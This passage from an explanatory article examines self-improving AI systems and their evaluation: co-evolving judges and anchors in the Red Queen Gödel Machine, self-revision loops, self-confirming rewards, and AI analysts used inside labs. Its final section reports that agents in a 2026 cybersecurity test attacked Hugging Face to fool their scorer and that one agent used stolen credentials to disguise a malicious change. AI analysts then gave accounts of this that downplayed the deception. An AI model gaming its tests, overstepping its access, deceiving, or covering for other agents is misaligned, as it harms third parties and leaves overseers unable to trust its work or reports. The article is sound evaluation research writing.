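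The starting grader scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning the format. When the original meta agent could also improve itself, it reached 61% over 200 rounds, compared with 64% for those that had evolved on other tasks, and that difference could be due to chance. The earlier evolution clearly gave the meta agents a head start, but it may not have raised the level they could eventually reach.

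The hyperagents also began to keep notes on their own versions. In one note, the agent ranked version 55 as the most accurate paper reviewer, at 63%, ahead of version 64 at 61%. On a test of about 100 papers, that is a difference of about two papers, which means very little. In a more useful note, the agent recorded that version 66 accepted 94% of papers and attributed this to an earlier change that had gone too far. The agent interpreted the scores itself, sometimes badly, but it did not produce them, so the next test could correct a mistaken interpretation.

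### Judges that improve too

Fixed tests stop showing improvement once systems score near the maximum, and some tasks, such as writing a research paper, have no answer key. But developers can test an AI reviewer by using conferences' past decisions to accept or reject thousands of papers as an answer key. They can then use the reviewer to grade papers written by AI.

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, build a self-improving system on this idea. They named it after a hypothesis in biology that species have to keep adapting because their competitors do too. The system evolves judges along with the agents they judge, and compares the judges on an *anchor*, a fixed set of cases with known answers. A run consists of stages:

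1. The system freezes one judge, which marks all the agents' work during the stage.
2. The system edits its own code as a hyperagent does, and the edits produce new judges as well as new agents. The new judges are tried on cases from the anchor.
3. At the end of the stage, the system compares the current judge with its challengers on the anchor. In a tie, the current judge stays.
4. If a challenger wins, the system freezes it for the next stage and erases every score that depended on the old judge.

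The system estimates a judge's accuracy cautiously when the judge has answered few cases. If a judge has been right S times and wrong F times, the system ranks it by the 5th percentile of the probability distribution Beta(1 + S, 1 + F), a low estimate that its true accuracy probably exceeds. A challenger that got all of its first five cases right scores only 61%, so a current judge that got 80 out of 100 right scores higher, at 73%, and keeps its place.

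When two judges have each answered 100 cases, the system will replace one that got 80 right with one that got 81 right. This rule is less strict than the one Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues describe in their plain-language account, where they write that a challenger wins only when they are fairly sure it is better. They prove a weaker guarantee, that the winner is at most 2η worse than the judge it replaces if every estimate is within η of the judge's true score on the anchor. With estimates accurate to within 3 percentage points, a replacement could therefore lower the true score by up to 6 points.

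The system must discard the old scores when it replaces a judge, because they came from a different standard. Suppose a lenient judge accepted 60 of writer A's 100 papers, and its stricter successor accepts 40 of writer B's 100. If the successor would have accepted only 30 of A's, B is the better writer by the new standard, but A will stay ahead as long as the old scores count. In a control run that kept the old scores, the ranking hardly changed after the judge was replaced. The system keeps the papers, so the new judge can score them again when needed. Each stage is twice as long as the one before, which keeps the total number of scores to redo to at most twice the number of evaluations in the run.

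Freezing the judge during a stage also prevents an agent from raising its marks by editing the judge. But the two still aren't independent, because they use the same language model, and in the two coding experiments, 83% and 90% of the accepted edits changed code that the coder and its reviewer shared. Iacob and colleagues count this as an advantage, because one good edit can improve both. A bad edit can also damage both, and a defect in the shared code may pass into the next judge unless the anchor exposes it.

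### What the changing judges achieved

The clearest gains were in writing papers. Using about the same amount of computing, a writer that evolved with changing judges had 38.8% of its papers accepted by a panel of four AI reviewers, compared with 21.8% for a writer that evolved with a fixed judge. One of the four reviewers came from the new system. Without that reviewer, the figures are 42% and 26%, so the gain does not depend on it. But the four reviewers' acceptance rates for the first writer's papers ranged from 2% to 81%, so they can't all be good judges of quality. No human expert read the papers.

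Coding is easier to assess because tests can show whether a program works. On the DeepSWE benchmark, the coder that evolved with a changing reviewer solved 23 of the 28 held-out tasks (82.1%), and the one without such a reviewer solved 21 (75.0%). On a second benchmark, the coder with the changing reviewer solved 119 of 166 tasks, against 116 for the other, at a lower search cost. Both results favour the coder with the changing reviewer, but only by two or three tasks, and neither is strong evidence by itself.

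The results on mathematical proofs are the most instructive. Each system wrote proofs for 20 Olympiad problems, and three AI graders marked them from 0 to 7. The best prover from the new system averaged 4.33, compared with 4.07 for a system built by human engineers. But one of the graders had evolved alongside that prover. Without that grader's scores, the averages are 4.03 and 4.08, and the lead disappears. The table gives the share of proofs that received full marks from each grader.

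| Prover | Existing hand-built grader | Grader from the fixed-judge run | Grader that evolved with the best prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built system | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Evolved with a fixed judge | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Evolved with changing judges, shorter run | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Evolved with changing judges, best | 40% | 45% | 60% |

The graders agree on the first three provers and differ only on the last. That prover's own grader gave full marks to 12 proofs, while the others gave full marks to 8 and 9. Its own grader may have been right, since it was the most accurate of those tested on a separate set of proofs marked by people. But the prover had not written those proofs. It had been trained throughout its development to score well with this grader's predecessors, and may have found a kind of mistake that they all missed. An expert could settle this by reading a few proofs.

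There is also evidence that a judge that never changes loses its value. By the end of a smaller experiment with a fixed reviewer, the reviewer was accepting all 75 of the writer's test papers, so it could not have distinguished a better writer from a worse one after that.

### What an anchor leaves out

The anchor for paper reviewing contained no papers written by AI, so a high score on it did not show how a reviewer would judge them. The reviewer from the fixed-judge run was the most accurate of those tested on human papers, agreeing with the conferences' decisions 88% of the time. It accepted 45% of the human papers, but 64% of the papers by one AI writer and 86% of those by another.

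Iacob and colleagues treat the difference as a bias and correct it with a second objective. Whenever a new reviewer takes over, they collect the AI-written papers that the old one accepted. At the next replacement, challengers earn credit for rejecting those papers as well as for their results on the anchor. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of the AI-written papers and 32% of the human ones. It had become rather harsh, since the conferences had accepted half of the human papers. Its accuracy on those papers was 80%.

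This works if the AI-written papers were bad. Nobody checked whether they were, and the method counts every one of them as a mistake by the old reviewer. If some deserved to be accepted, the new reviewer learned to reject good work. Similar acceptance rates suggest fairness only if the two groups of papers are similar in quality, and the anchor could not show whether they were.

The researchers acknowledge that if the anchor is small, noisy or biased, the judges can drift away from what it was meant to measure. They also note that a good anchor keeps the judges accurate but limits them to the distinctions it already contains. Iacob and colleagues suggest using the anchor as a guardrail while other objectives drive the improvement, as with the AI-written papers. Those objectives then need a separate justification, which the anchor cannot provide.

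An anchor can also go out of date. A judge might evaluate forecasts about bridges from the last decade perfectly but do badly once builders change how they report delays.

### Loops with nothing outside them

Letting a model review its own answers repeatedly takes less work than assembling an anchor. *The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) tested this approach with three small language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model answered a question and then revised its answer over ten rounds. The 144 sequences covered arithmetic, programming, explanation and reflection. In half of them, the model received one outside check in the third round, such as a calculation or a verified fact.

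Without the outside check, the amount of text that changed between successive versions fell by 55% from the first two rounds to the sixth and seventh. The fall ranged from 37% for Google's model to 84% for Anthropic's. The amount of change was 28% higher just after the outside check than just before it.

These figures measure how much the models rewrote their answers, not whether the answers improved. A model that has found the right answer ought to stop changing it, and a model can change a lot of text without correcting anything. Accuracy is more telling. On arithmetic and programming, it stayed level or fell slightly during the unaided rounds, so the models were settling on wrong answers as well as right ones. DeVilling does not show that the outside check made the answers more accurate. The study also used small models from 2024, and newer models may correct themselves better.

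DeVilling argues that the limit is structural, because a system that receives no new evidence can only rearrange what it has. That is true of facts about the world, but reasoning can also reveal consequences that nobody had noticed. The forecaster had no new evidence about the bridge, but it discovered that its faster rule was faulty when it read the same six reports in a different order. Unlike a system that is only asked to "improve your answer", the forecaster had a definite test that its answer could fail.

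When a model also trains on its own verdicts, the mistakes can grow. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, explain how, using a common method in which a model answers a question several times and rewards every answer that matches the most popular one. Suppose it answers ten times:

- If seven answers agree and are right, and the other three are wrong, all ten rewards are correct.
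- If four answers agree on a wrong number, three are right and the other three are all different and wrong, the method rewards four wrong answers and denies three right ones. Seven of the ten rewards are incorrect.
- If seven answers agree on a wrong number, two are right and one is something else, nine of the ten rewards are incorrect.

Training then makes the popular answer more popular, so if the model is confidently wrong, the next round of rewards is even less accurate. Rewarding each answer in proportion to its popularity reduces the problem. In the last case, it lowers the average error in the reward from 0.9 to 0.66.

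Tan and colleagues also trained a small model on arithmetic with deliberately corrupted rewards. For the same total error, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones. A model that rewards its own answers tends to make the more harmful error of rewarding wrong ones.

The proposed remedy is to set the rewards with a group of models instead of one, and to treat disagreement within the group as a sign that a popular answer may be wrong. This improved results by 6.2% over the best single-model method and came within 3.6% of training with verified answers. Mistakes that most of the group share will still get through.

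### AI analysts inside the companies

Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software that evaluates it, and the missing markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine are a reason to worry about this. Even if the model has no harmful aims, an engineer under time pressure might accept a harmless-looking change to a log format without realising that a score depended on that format.

As a simple precaution, engineers could rerun the evaluation software after every change to it, using saved answers from older models for which they already know the correct scores. If the scores change, the software must be the cause, because the answers are the same. The saved answers should include examples of the faults the test is meant to detect, because software that misses those faults will still score good answers correctly.

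Outside investigators have also come to depend on AI analysts. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test coordinated a several-day attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Semafor reports that roughly 700 agents took part and that the attack was part of a broader effort to fool the software that scored the test. METR, the nonprofit that ran the trials of programmers' AI tools, investigated. According to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reproduces the opening of METR's report, two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days.

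The three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, with as much text as 10,000 novels, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Reading the transcripts would have taken them nine years, even if each of them read a novel's worth every day, so they used AI to analyse the material. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had played a minor part in the incident.

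METR described one case in which AI review went wrong. An agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave the change an innocent description. The AI analyst that wrote up the episode did not make clear that the agent's actions were malicious and deceptive, and METR considered its account substantially misleading. METR then had a second AI analyst review the case, and it replied that the first account might have been too severe because other agents had approved the change.

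METR didn't see either analyst lie outright and had no specific evidence that they played down the deception on purpose. But the second opinion moved the verdict further from METR's view, so anyone who had treated it as an independent check would have become more confident in the wrong conclusion. One case can't show how often this happens, but investigators could measure it by mixing in transcripts that people have already judged. They could also compare analysts from several companies.

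The companies have since given some outside evaluators longer access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had access much like that of its own staff. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

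Evaluators who work inside a company can find out how a test was built, who changed it and whether the model under test wrote any of the changes. A published score shows none of this. But the evaluators depend on the company for access, which might make them reluctant to criticise it. A longer stay also leaves them with far more text than they can read, so they will have to choose which transcripts to read themselves. If an AI analyst chooses for them, it can hide an episode by leaving out the transcript.
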